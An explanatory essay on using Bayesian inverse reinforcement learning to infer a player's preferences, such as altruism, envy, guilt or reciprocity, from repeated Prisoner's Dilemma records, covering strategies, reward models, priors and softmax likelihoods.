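# Inferring human preferences from repeated Prisoner's Dilemma play with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

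## What is the problem to be solved?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from what they do. Its Bayesian form gives a probability distribution over the values the person might hold, which is useful when different values could explain the same behaviour, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, two people choose whether to cooperate or defect, and a player who defects earns more in that round at the other's expense. Researchers have observed people playing it since 1950, and the records look useful for learning how much people care about one another. Few researchers have applied the method to exactly this game.

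Suppose Ana plays ten rounds with a stranger, Ben, and both cooperate every time. Ana may be kind and want Ben to earn well. She may care only about her own winnings and have calculated that defecting would cost her more in later rounds than it earned her immediately. Or she may just be repeating her previous move out of habit. Her first ten moves are the same in each case, but her eleventh may differ. If the experimenter announces that round eleven is the last, a kind Ana still cooperates, a calculating Ana defects, and an Ana who plays from habit probably cooperates again.

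### The game, once and repeated

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives Ana's points first and Ben's second. Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied such games at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Although R is called the reward, it is a payoff that the experimenter fixes. For inference, a player's reward is what an outcome is worth to that player, which may differ from the points.

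In a single round, a selfish player does best by defecting. If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore "dominates" cooperation, meaning it earns her more points whatever Ben does. Ben faces the same payoffs, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

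The argument assumes only that each player knows her own payoffs and values nothing but her own points. If Ana counted Ben's points as fully as her own, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 to her, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 5. She would then cooperate whatever Ben did. Cooperation in a single round is therefore fairly direct evidence that a player values something besides her own points or has misunderstood the game.

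Repetition makes that evidence harder to interpret, because Ben can now answer a defection in later rounds. The effect of this depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If selfish players know it lasts exactly ten rounds, they treat the tenth as a one-round game and defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People do not seem to follow it far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they behave much the same in long games of known and unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

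Most theorists remove the known ending by having the game continue after each round with probability γ, so that it lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average. The mathematics is almost the same if γ is instead a discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round's points relative to this round's. With real people, though, the γ a player uses can differ from the chance of continuing that the experimenter sets. Ana may also be impatient, or plan only a round or two ahead, and nobody can see the γ she actually uses.

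A selfish player can do best by cooperating if γ is large enough. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, he cooperates first and then copies Ana's last move. If Ana cooperates now and in the next round, she gets 3 + 3γ. If she defects now and cooperates in the next round, she gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, when Ben retaliates. Either way, Ben cooperates in the round after that, so the rest of the game is the same and doesn't affect the comparison. Cooperating now is therefore at least as good as defecting when 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3, which corresponds to an average game of at least three rounds.

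Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so constant cooperation beats it once γ passes 1/2. A purely selfish player facing tit-for-tat does best by always defecting when γ is below 1/4, by alternating between defection and cooperation when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and by always cooperating when γ is above 2/3. If γ is 0.9, a selfish, far-sighted player would have made the same ten cooperative moves as Ana. If γ is 0.5, she would have earned more by alternating, so the observer needs an explanation other than pure selfishness for her cooperation.

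### What Ana thinks Ben is doing

The threshold of 2/3 applies when Ben plays tit-for-tat, and other strategies give other thresholds. The five below recur throughout the literature. Each consists of an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round (C for cooperate, D for defect, the player's own move first). The last column shows when it would be in a selfish Ana's interest to cooperate in every round with a Ben who plays that strategy.

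| Ben's strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Constant cooperation earns Ana the most when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | never |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | never |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | γ ≥ 2/3 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | never, with these payoffs |

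A grim-trigger player cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for good, so Ana has more to lose and a lower γ is enough to keep her cooperating. A win-stay lose-shift player (also called Pavlov) repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. If Ben plays this way, he responds to Ana's defection by defecting in the next round, and if she defects in that round too, he goes back to cooperating. Ana collects 5 + γ over the two rounds, against 3 + 3γ for cooperating. The undiscounted totals are equal, but defecting brings the larger payoff first, so Ana earns more by defecting for any γ below 1.

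Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against a field of 63 entries. In a close replication of the tournament in the mid-2000s, it finished fourteenth of fifty. But when two tit-for-tat players each make occasional mistakes, one mistake starts a long run of alternating defections, and over a long game they average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get without mistakes. By contrast, two win-stay lose-shift players both defect once after a mistake and then return to cooperation.

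The last column of the table poses a problem for the observer. The inference from Ana's ten moves to her values depends on how she expected Ben to play, and the record contains only the two players' moves. If she thought he was playing tit-for-tat and γ was 0.9, cooperating was in her own interest and reveals almost nothing about kindness. If she thought he would cooperate whatever she did, she gave up 2 points in every round for his sake.

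The record also reveals little about which strategy Ana herself was using. Four of the five players in the table never defect first, so any two of them will cooperate for ever and their records will look the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program called Adaptive Pavlov, whose designer wanted to identify each opponent early and then play the best reply to it. Provoking the opponent, starting with a defection in the first round, would have told the familiar strategies apart in three moves, but it would also have ended any chance of cooperation with a grim-trigger player. The designer instead opened with six rounds of tit-for-tat, which cannot separate the strategies that never defect first. A researcher reading old experimental records cannot provoke the players, and can tell these strategies apart only if the players' partners happened to defect.

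Even then, some differences between strategies would not show. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) lists all 32 rules that have a fixed opening and a fixed reply to each outcome of the previous round. Four of them amount to "always defect" and four to "always cooperate", because the rules in each group differ only in their replies after a move that the player never makes.

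### From values to choices and back

To infer values from moves, an observer first needs a model of how values lead to moves. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define by five components. The states are the situations in which the agent may find itself. For Ana, these can be the opening and the four possible outcomes of the last round. The actions here are C and D. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. In this game they amount to Ben's strategy, because the model treats Ben as part of the environment. The last two components are the discount factor γ and the reward function r, which gives the worth of each action in each state to the agent. The r is lower-case because R already stands for a payoff.

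A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V of a state, under a given policy, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The Q-value goes one step finer. It is the total the agent can expect after taking a particular action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

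where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value.

Suppose Ana is playing a tit-for-tat Ben, γ is 0.8, and Ana is selfish, so that r is her points. When Ben is about to cooperate, the value of her position is 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, which is also the Q-value of cooperating. If she defects, she gets 5 now, but Ben will defect next. Her best move then is to cooperate, which earns 0 in that round but restores cooperation, and so is worth 0 + 0.8 × 15 = 12. Defecting therefore has a Q-value of 5 + 0.8 × 12 = 14.6, which is 0.4 less than cooperating.

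If Ana instead values Ben's points as much as her own, the same steps give 30 for cooperating and 28.2 for defecting, a margin of 1.8. She should cooperate whether she is selfish or not, but a selfish Ana is close to indifferent, so we would expect her to defect by mistake more often. These mistakes are therefore evidence about her preferences, though a careless player who values the other's points may make as many of them as a careful selfish one.

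Reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest value, given rewards or experience of them. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or from a record of states and actions, and infers the reward function that best explains it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) restates his formulation. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, "in a variety of circumstances", and if possible a record of what the agent sensed and a model of its environment. From these, the observer must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ana's ten rounds offer little variety, because she faced the same situation in all nine rounds after the first.

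Ng and Russell (2000) formalized the proposal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of these require the whole policy, but the third needs only a finite set of recorded paths, which is all an experimenter has.

The set of reward functions is large, which was an immediate problem for them. It always includes the function that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose among the functions, they picked one that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by as much as possible. This method is quick to compute, but its preference for wide margins is a convention. It would choose the kind Ana over the other Ana described above, because her margin is 1.8 rather than 0.4, before Ana had done anything to distinguish the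 two. A Bayesian observer instead keeps both candidates and assigns a probability to each.

### Copying or explaining

Somebody who only wants a machine that plays as Ana does might skip inferring her values. Imitation learning is any method that learns behaviour from demonstrations, and the simplest kind is behavioural cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes behavioural cloning as learning a mapping from states to actions without explicitly modelling the reward function. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces behavioural cloning to work by Pomerleau in 1988.

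A clone of Ana would learn to open with C and to play C after mutual cooperation. It would learn nothing about the other three states, because Ana was never in them. If Ben defects in round eleven, the clone has to guess how to reply. It also has to guess if it defects by mistake, and one bad guess can lead to another. This problem is well known in robotics, where a slightly misaligned grasp produces a view of the object that no demonstration contained, so "low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success" (*Physical AI*, 2026).

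This point can be overstated. *Physical AI* also reports that cloning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not, and it traces failures to causes such as thin data coverage rather than to supervised learning as such. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites recent theory identifying settings where the guarantees for cloning do not weaken as the task gets longer. With records from thousands of players, many of whom had partners who defected, a clone would have plenty of examples for all five states.

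More data of the same kind does not help when the game changes. Suppose the chance of another round drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and Ben still plays tit-for-tat. A clone trained on the old games goes on cooperating, since nothing in its inputs has changed. An observer who has inferred a reward function can put the new γ into the model and solve it again. The selfish Ana should now alternate between defection and cooperation, and the kind one should cooperate as before. The reason for inferring rewards, according to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), is that a reward function remains usable for planning in an environment with different dynamics or extra constraints. Arora and Doshi credit the underlying point to Russell, who held that rewards transfer better than policies because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned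 policy useless. This advantage depends on inferring the right reward. An observer who mistakes the selfish Ana for the kind one will predict steady cooperation in the shorter game and be wrong in every second round.

AI systems that deal with people need to infer what those people want, both to predict their behavior and to help them. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, argue that driverless cars will have to infer the mental states of drivers and pedestrians to predict what they will do. Ruiz-Serra and Harré see inverse reinforcement learning as a possible algorithm for this inference, with the reward function representing a person's desires.

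Helping Ana depends even more directly on what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) therefore models assistance as a game in which the machine shares the human's reward but doesn't know at first what it is. Suppose a program advises Ana on her next move after the game has become shorter. If she wants points, it should sometimes tell her to defect. If she wants Ben to do well, that advice would work against her goal. A program that simply copied her ten earlier moves would recommend cooperation in both cases.

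## What can a preference be in this game?

Before inferring Ana's values, a researcher has to decide which values she could have. If the researcher considers only degrees of kindness, they will mistake envy, or a wish to get even, for low kindness. The table gives four candidate reward functions. Each row shows what the outcomes of a round are worth to Ana and how many parameters the researcher must estimate to describe her values. The researcher must also estimate her γ, her expectations about Ben and her tendency to make mistakes, which the table doesn't count.

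| What Ana values | Both cooperate | Only Ana cooperates | Only Ana defects | Both defect | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own points | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Her own points plus λ times Ben's | 3 + 3λ | 5λ | 5 | 1 + λ | 1 |
| Her own points, less envy (e) and guilt (g) over unequal outcomes | 3 | −5e | 5 − 5g | 1 | 2 |
| Her own points plus a bonus (b) for mutual cooperation | 3 + b | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

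Suppose Ana is selfish and is playing the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Her values contain nothing to estimate, so the researcher has to explain all her moves by her patience, her beliefs about Ben or her mistakes. If she cooperates in a round she knows is the last, only a mistake can explain it.

### Caring about the partner's points

The simplest unselfish preference includes an altruism weight λ, which is how much Ana values one of Ben's points relative to one of her own. If Ben cooperates, Ana gives up 2 points by cooperating and he gains 3, so she is willing to cooperate when 3λ > 2, or λ > 2/3. If Ben defects, she gives up 1 point by cooperating and he gains 4, so she is willing to cooperate when λ > 1/4.

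When λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, Ana therefore prefers to cooperate with a defector and to defect on a cooperator, because she gives up fewer points for each point Ben gains when he defects. With λ = 0.5, the outcomes in the table are worth 4.5, 2.5, 5 and 1.5 to her. If Ben has the same λ, they are in effect playing Chicken, a game in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Above 2/3, cooperation is better for Ana whatever Ben does, so she no longer faces a dilemma.

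The odd range comes from these particular payoffs. *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) used 2600, 2000, 1200 and 200 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 600 and raises the partner's by 1800, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1000 and raises the partner's by 1400. The thresholds become 1/3 and 5/7, which reverses their order. If Ana had λ = 0.5, she would cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors in this game, but do the opposite under the original payoffs.

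λ can also be negative. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a scale on which −1 means that a player values harming the other as much as gaining herself. Two such players are in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss. If both have λ = 1, they want the same thing, the largest total. What a single λ cannot express is a kindness that depends on how Ben behaves. Ana would care as much about a Ben who had defected nine times as about one who had cooperated nine times.

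It is also unclear what λ should multiply. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that players know one another's rewards, which they think reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. Strangers in an experiment can see each other's points, but not what the points are worth to the other person. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (October 2026) tested AI agents that don't need to know the others' rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate what it would have gained in the others' place. In two of the three games they tried, the best of these agents did as well as agents that could see the others' true rewards. In the third, agents with the true rewards earned more in total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. If Ana and Ben both care only about points, Ana's estimate of Ben's reward is his points, and the formula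 does not change. If Ana enjoys cooperating and Ben doesn't, she will overestimate what her cooperation is worth to him.

### Disliking unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike inequality in either direction:

r = own − e · max(partner − own, 0) − g · max(own − partner, 0)

The weight on being behind (envy) is e, and the weight on being ahead (guilt) is g. Fehr and Schmidt call them α and β, but some later papers swap the letters. They assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt and that g lies between 0 and 1. With g = 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With g = 1, she would throw a dollar away to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. They also believed that some people enjoy being ahead, but left such people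 out of the model because they would hardly change the outcomes of the games they studied.

Guilt matters to Ana when she defects on a cooperating Ben and ends up 5 points ahead. That outcome is worth 5 − 5g to her. If g is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation, so she prefers to cooperate when Ben does. No amount of guilt makes her want to cooperate with a defector, because she would then be the one behind. She therefore wants to match Ben's move when her g is above 0.4. If Ben's g is also above 0.4, they are playing a coordination game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

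Her choice in such a game depends on how much she trusts Ben to cooperate. If g and e are both 0.6, the four outcomes are worth 3, −3, 2 and 1, and in a single round she should cooperate only if she thinks he is at least 80% likely to. With the same guilt and no envy, 50% would be enough. Envy never gives her a reason to cooperate, but it raises the level of trust she needs. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found that the guilt and envy weights they estimated turned every Prisoner's Dilemma in the data into a coordination game.

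Guilt is a form of altruism that applies only when a player is ahead, and g = 0.4 corresponds exactly to λ = 2/3. Envy is a negative altruism that applies when she is behind. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, put both into one formula:

r = (1 − w) · own + w · partner

The weight w is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when she is behind. With the 5/3/1/0 payoffs, Ana returns cooperation if ρ > 0.4 and cooperates with a defector if σ > 0.2. In ordinary altruism ρ and σ are equal, and in inequity aversion ρ is positive and σ is negative.

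Charness and Rabin thought that economists had exaggerated people's dislike of inequality, partly because the usual games could not distinguish it from a wish to raise the total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both motives favour returning Ben's cooperation, because when Ana does so the total rises from 5 to 6 and a gap of 5 points closes. The motives conflict when Ben defects, because Ana's cooperation then raises the total from 2 to 5 but opens a gap of 5. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, about half of the subjects made sacrifices that increased inequality when the sacrifices were small and raised the total. They did not claim to have disproved inequity aversion, since people differ. But a researcher who assumes that e cannot be negative rules out, before seeing any data, the possibility that Ana would knowingly cooperate with a defector in the last round.

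In a repeated game, the modeller must also choose whether to measure inequality in each round or in the running totals. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns defecting on each other, and g and e are both 0.6. If Ana compares points round by round, a round is worth 2 to her when she defects and −3 when Ben does, which is worse on average than mutual defection. If she compares totals after every second round, the totals are equal and she has averaged 2.5 per round. Mohamed and colleagues use discounted running totals, on the grounds that a single reward is a poor guide to who is ahead.

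A player who compares totals can also retaliate. If Ben has defected once and leads by 5 points, Ana can catch up by defecting once while he cooperates, but she stays 5 points behind if she cooperates. Once they are level, her guilt makes her cooperate again. She has behaved like a tit-for-tat player without wanting to punish him.

Guilt too weak to make Ana cooperate in a single round can still support cooperation in a long game. If g and e are both 0.2 and Ana compares points round by round, she would defect in a one-round game. But against a tit-for-tat Ben, she does best by always cooperating if γ is at least 1/3, whereas a selfish player needs a γ of at least 2/3. *Patience or Fairness?* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2012) describes fairness as a substitute for patience in the repeated game. An observer who sees steady cooperation at γ = 0.5 could therefore explain it either by a little guilt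 or by Ana being more patient than the experimenter's γ implies.

### A bonus for cooperating together

Ana may simply enjoy it when both players cooperate. Chakraborty models this by adding a fixed bonus to her points after mutual cooperation. With a bonus above 2, she prefers to cooperate if Ben cooperates, but she still prefers to defect if he defects, however large the bonus, so this is again a coordination game. In a single round, a bonus of 3 has the same effect as a guilt of 0.6 with no envy, because both make cooperating worth 1 more than defecting if Ben cooperates and 1 less if he defects.

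Chakraborty also considers a sense of duty, which rewards a player for cooperating whatever the partner does. If this reward is more than 1 point, Ana cooperates with a defector, and if it is more than 2, she cooperates with anyone. Between 1 and 2, the game is Chicken, as it was with moderate altruism.

A fixed bonus and altruism have different effects when the stakes change. In one of Chakraborty's treatments, the payoffs in each round were a quarter of those in the round before. In Ana's game, this would shrink the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 2 points to 0.5 and then to 0.125. A bonus of 0.3 would outweigh that gain only from the third round on. An altruist's thresholds would stay the same, because what she gives up and what Ben gains shrink together. However, the bonus alone cannot express concern for Ben, because it leaves Ana with no reason to give him anything if she expects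 him to defect.

### Rewards that depend on the past

None of these formulas, applied round by round, lets Ana's values depend on what Ben did earlier. The most flexible alternative is a table with a separate number for each action in each state. There are five states, the opening and the four possible outcomes of the last round, so with two actions the table has ten numbers. To describe a taste for reciprocity, the researcher could start from Ana's own points and add 3 for cooperating whenever Ben has just cooperated. She would then cooperate after his cooperation and defect after his defection, even in the last round. In effect, she plays the Prisoner's Dilemma after he defects and, after he cooperates, a game in which cooperating is always better.

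The table is too flexible, because it can make any rule with a fixed reply in each state optimal. For example, if the researcher enters 1 for every move that tit-for-tat prescribes and 0 for every other move, tit-for-tat becomes optimal for any γ and against any partner. Such a table amounts to behavioural cloning, and it can't be used to predict what Ana would do if the payoffs changed. It also can't represent a grudge over something that happened two rounds ago. A table with one more round of history would need 42 numbers.

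A simpler approach is to let altruism depend on Ben's record. Chakraborty considers a λ that falls as the partner defects in a larger share of rounds, and that may turn into spite. Suppose Ana's λ is 0.8 minus that share. In a single round, she cooperates whatever Ben does if he has defected in fewer than about 13% of rounds so far, and defects whatever he does if he has defected in more than 55%. In between, her λ is in the odd range where she would cooperate only if he defects. Planning ahead is also harder, because her move now affects what Ben does next, and therefore how much she will care about him later.

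Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, modelled something similar as irritation in the repeated trust game. In this game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Their earlier model, which gave each player a fixed level of guilt, produced investments that were too smooth. In one pair, the investor cut the investment to zero after each of two poor returns, but the model did so in only 11% and 13.5% of simulated games. They therefore let a player who gets less than expected switch to a state in which she may refuse to cooperate at all. A defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma can provoke the same switch, but the numbers from the trust game don't carry over, because only the investor in a trust game can end the exchange by keeping the money.

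Ana's values might instead depend on her own past and not on Ben. Suppose her reward in each round is the points she earns minus some fraction k of the points she earned in the previous round. In a game with no fixed end, she still ranks strategies as a selfish player would. Each point adds 1 to her reward now and subtracts k in the next round, so all points lose the same share of their value.

The comparison does matter if she minds only decreases. If each point of decrease lowers her utility by 0.2, alternating between 5 and 0 becomes less attractive, and she always cooperates with a tit-for-tat Ben once γ reaches 1/2 instead of 2/3. One number is enough to describe this preference. She still prefers more points to fewer in every round, so she is still playing a Prisoner's Dilemma and will defect in the last round. Self-referenced social preferences are different, despite the name, because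 an agent with them cares about what happens to others and uses its own reward only as a point of comparison.

### Is reciprocity a preference or a strategy?

Researchers disagree about whether a reward function should include reciprocity. *Why social preferences matter* treats reciprocity as a preference and distinguishes it from cooperation in repeated games, where people expect to profit later. A reciprocal person responds to friendly or hostile acts "even if no material gains can be expected".

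The best evidence for this view comes from games with no later rounds. Charness and Rabin had people choose between the same two allocations after different moves by another player. After a selfish move, people were less willing to sacrifice for that player and more willing to reduce the player's payoff. They had nothing to gain from this later, and a fixed weight on the other's payoff cannot explain the change, since the available payoffs were the same. Charness and Rabin therefore subtract θ from w when the other player has misbehaved. If Ana's ρ is 0.5 and θ is 0.2, she returns cooperation at first but stops after Ben defects, because her weight falls to 0.3, below the threshold of 0.4.

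Those who see reciprocity as a strategy can reply that a taste for reciprocity isn't needed to explain cooperation in the repeated game, since patience alone can make a selfish player cooperate. Kreps and colleagues argued in 1982 that even when players know when the game will end, a selfish player may cooperate for a while if she thinks her partner might be someone who returns cooperation. Charness and Rabin's own results only partly support the view that reciprocity is a preference, since they found that people punished unkindness but did little to reward kindness.

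A player who copies her partner's last move in the final round seems to be acting on a preference, but it need not be a preference for reciprocity. Suppose Ana places a bonus of 3 on mutual cooperation, so that she cooperates in a final round if she thinks Ben is at least 50% likely to do so. If she puts this at 70% after he has cooperated and 30% after he has defected, she will copy his last move because her expectations have changed, even though her values have not. Chakraborty favours this explanation. The players responded to their partner's most recent move even when one of them had defected early on, whereas altruism that fades with each defection should have left them less forgiving.

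The one-shot experiments are good evidence that some people have a taste for punishing unkindness. They don't show that this taste drives play in the middle of a long game, where calculation would produce the same moves. So it seems sensible to let planning and beliefs explain what they can, and to include a single term such as θ for retaliation that occurs even when there are no future rounds. Even that term is crude, because people may care about why Ben defected. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter, but left them out because a theory that includes them is much harder to apply. Ana's state would have to include her beliefs about Ben's intentions as well as the last two moves.

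### How many numbers to allow

If a preference is described by one or two numbers, a researcher can learn something about it from a short record, explain it in words and apply it to new payoffs. But a precise estimate can still misdescribe the player if the model is too simple. If Ana is kind until Ben defects and vindictive afterwards, a single λ will fall somewhere in between and describe her in neither phase. Charness and Rabin warned against too quickly adopting simple models that ignore something as common as reciprocity.

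A free table avoids that mistake but needs far more data. Six of its ten numbers are for the three states that Ana never reached in her ten rounds with Ben.

Backhaus and Breitmoser show that letting parameters vary between treatments can hide the difference between theories. When they used one set of four parameters for all 32 treatments in their data, inequity aversion fitted clearly better than altruism, scoring 22,608 against 24,309 on a measure where lower is better. When each treatment had its own parameters, the scores were 21,452 and 21,451. Five numbers were enough to describe the cooperative players' strategies in each treatment, so a model with four free parameters per treatment could fit almost anything.

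Their simpler model is easier to interpret, but its labels may still be wrong. It fitted best with a γ of almost zero, which means that players looked no further than the current round. Backhaus and Breitmoser point out that the value a player places on an outcome may then include what she expects to follow from it. If Ana dislikes defecting on Ben because she expects him to retaliate, this model would label her foresight as guilt.

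## How does Bayesian inference turn a record of play into a reward function?

Whichever reward functions a researcher decides to consider, the calculation has the same five steps:

1. Describe the game as a decision process, with the partner's strategy as part of the environment.
2. Give each candidate reward function a prior probability, before looking at the player's choices.
3. For each candidate, work out the Q-values of cooperating and defecting in every state.
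4. Turn the Q-values into choice probabilities, and multiply together the probabilities of the choices the player made. The product is the candidate's likelihood.
5. Multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to treat the problem this way.

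### Making the partner part of the environment

As before, Ana's states are the opening and the four possible outcomes of the last round. Ben's strategy determines the transition probabilities, where p(b | s) is the chance that he plays b in state s. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) generalizes this to partners whose strategy depends on the last k rounds. The states are then all possible sequences of k pairs of moves (sixteen when k = 2), and the player never needs to remember more than k rounds to respond optimally.

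Ana and Ben move at the same time, so she doesn't know the outcome of the round when she chooses. Her reward for an action is therefore an average over his possible moves:

r(s, a) = Σ p(b | s) · u(a, b)

Here u(a, b) is what the outcome is worth to her under the candidate reward function, and the sum runs over Ben's two moves. Against a partner with a fixed strategy of this kind, the Q-values obey the Bellman optimality equation, which *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) applies to this game:

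Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(b | s) · max Q((a, b), a′)

The pair (a, b) is the next state. The maximum is over Ana's next action a′, so the equation assumes that she plays as well as possible afterwards.

The researcher has to estimate p(b | s), usually by counting. In their ten rounds, Ben cooperated all nine times that he and Ana had just cooperated. If the researcher starts by treating every probability of cooperation as equally likely, these nine replies raise the estimate for that state from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. The record contains no replies to the other three outcomes, so their estimates stay at 50%. These missing replies matter most, because the Q-value of defecting depends on how Ben would have answered. The researcher must estimate them from other games or assume a strategy such as tit-for-tat. Strictly, the model should use the replies Ana expected, which may differ from the ones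 Ben would have given.

The reduction also requires Ben's strategy to stay fixed. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the claim that a player in a game faces an ordinary decision process is exact when the other players' strategies are fixed and false when they are learning. A partner who adapts therefore requires a different model.

The researcher could instead model both players as strategic. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) assumes that the observed pair of strategies is an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. If each reward function has a single equilibrium, its likelihood is 1 when the observed strategies match that equilibrium and 0 when they don't. This method doesn't allow for mistakes, requires the players' complete strategies, and covers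 only zero-sum games, which exclude the Prisoner's Dilemma. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid these restrictions by assuming a "quantal response equilibrium", in which each player chooses somewhat randomly and allows for the other's randomness. Their approach could handle Ana and Ben, but the researcher would have to infer both players' rewards at once. If the researcher only wants to learn Ana's values, treating Ben as part of the environment is simpler.

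### Choosing a prior

A prior is a judgment of how plausible each reward function is before the researcher sees any choices. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for problems where every state has its own reward. A uniform prior between two bounds suits a researcher who has no idea what the rewards are. A normal or Laplace distribution around zero suits problems where most states hardly matter, and a distribution with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few clear goals.

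In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the experimenter pays the players according to their points, so Ana's reward probably depends on those points. A reasonable prior for the altruism weight λ might be centred a little above zero, with some probability on negative values, which represent spite, and little probability that she values Ben's points far more than her own.

If the researcher instead uses the table of ten rewards, the prior should treat them as correlated, because a player who enjoys cooperating after one outcome probably enjoys it after others. In a simplified soccer game, Lin and colleagues found that the correlations in the prior affected the quality of the learned rewards more than its mean did. Using a single λ is the extreme case of correlation, since one number then determines all ten rewards.

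Methods without an explicit prior still depend on an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's rule of preferring a wide margin gives the same reward function as picking the most probable one under a Laplace prior, provided the observer knows the player's complete policy and that policy is optimal.

### From Q-values to choices

If Ana always chose the action with the higher Q-value, a single slip would rule out every candidate under which it was a slip. The usual likelihood therefore makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

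P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

This is the softmax rule, and the sum runs over both actions. With two actions, only the gap between their Q-values matters. If cooperating is worth Δ more than defecting, Ana cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). When the rationality parameter β is zero, this probability is one half regardless of the gap. As β grows, she becomes almost certain to choose the action with the higher Q-value.

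Ramachandran and Amir assume that the player tries to maximise her reward, does not experiment, and follows the same policy throughout. Her choices are then independent once the states are known, so the researcher can multiply their probabilities. Multiplying them would be wrong if Ana spent the first few rounds testing Ben. The researcher can leave out the probabilities of Ben's moves. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) shows that these are the same whatever Ana's reward is, so they cancel when the researcher compares candidate reward functions.

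The denominator depends on the candidate reward, so it does not cancel. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior absorbs it into a constant, a step that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call ad hoc and "probably the weakest point in this approach". In the example below, an altruistic Ana's Q-values are about 30 higher than a selfish Ana's only because she counts Ben's points as well as her own. Without the denominator, each move she made, even a defection, would favour altruism by a factor of around ten trillion.

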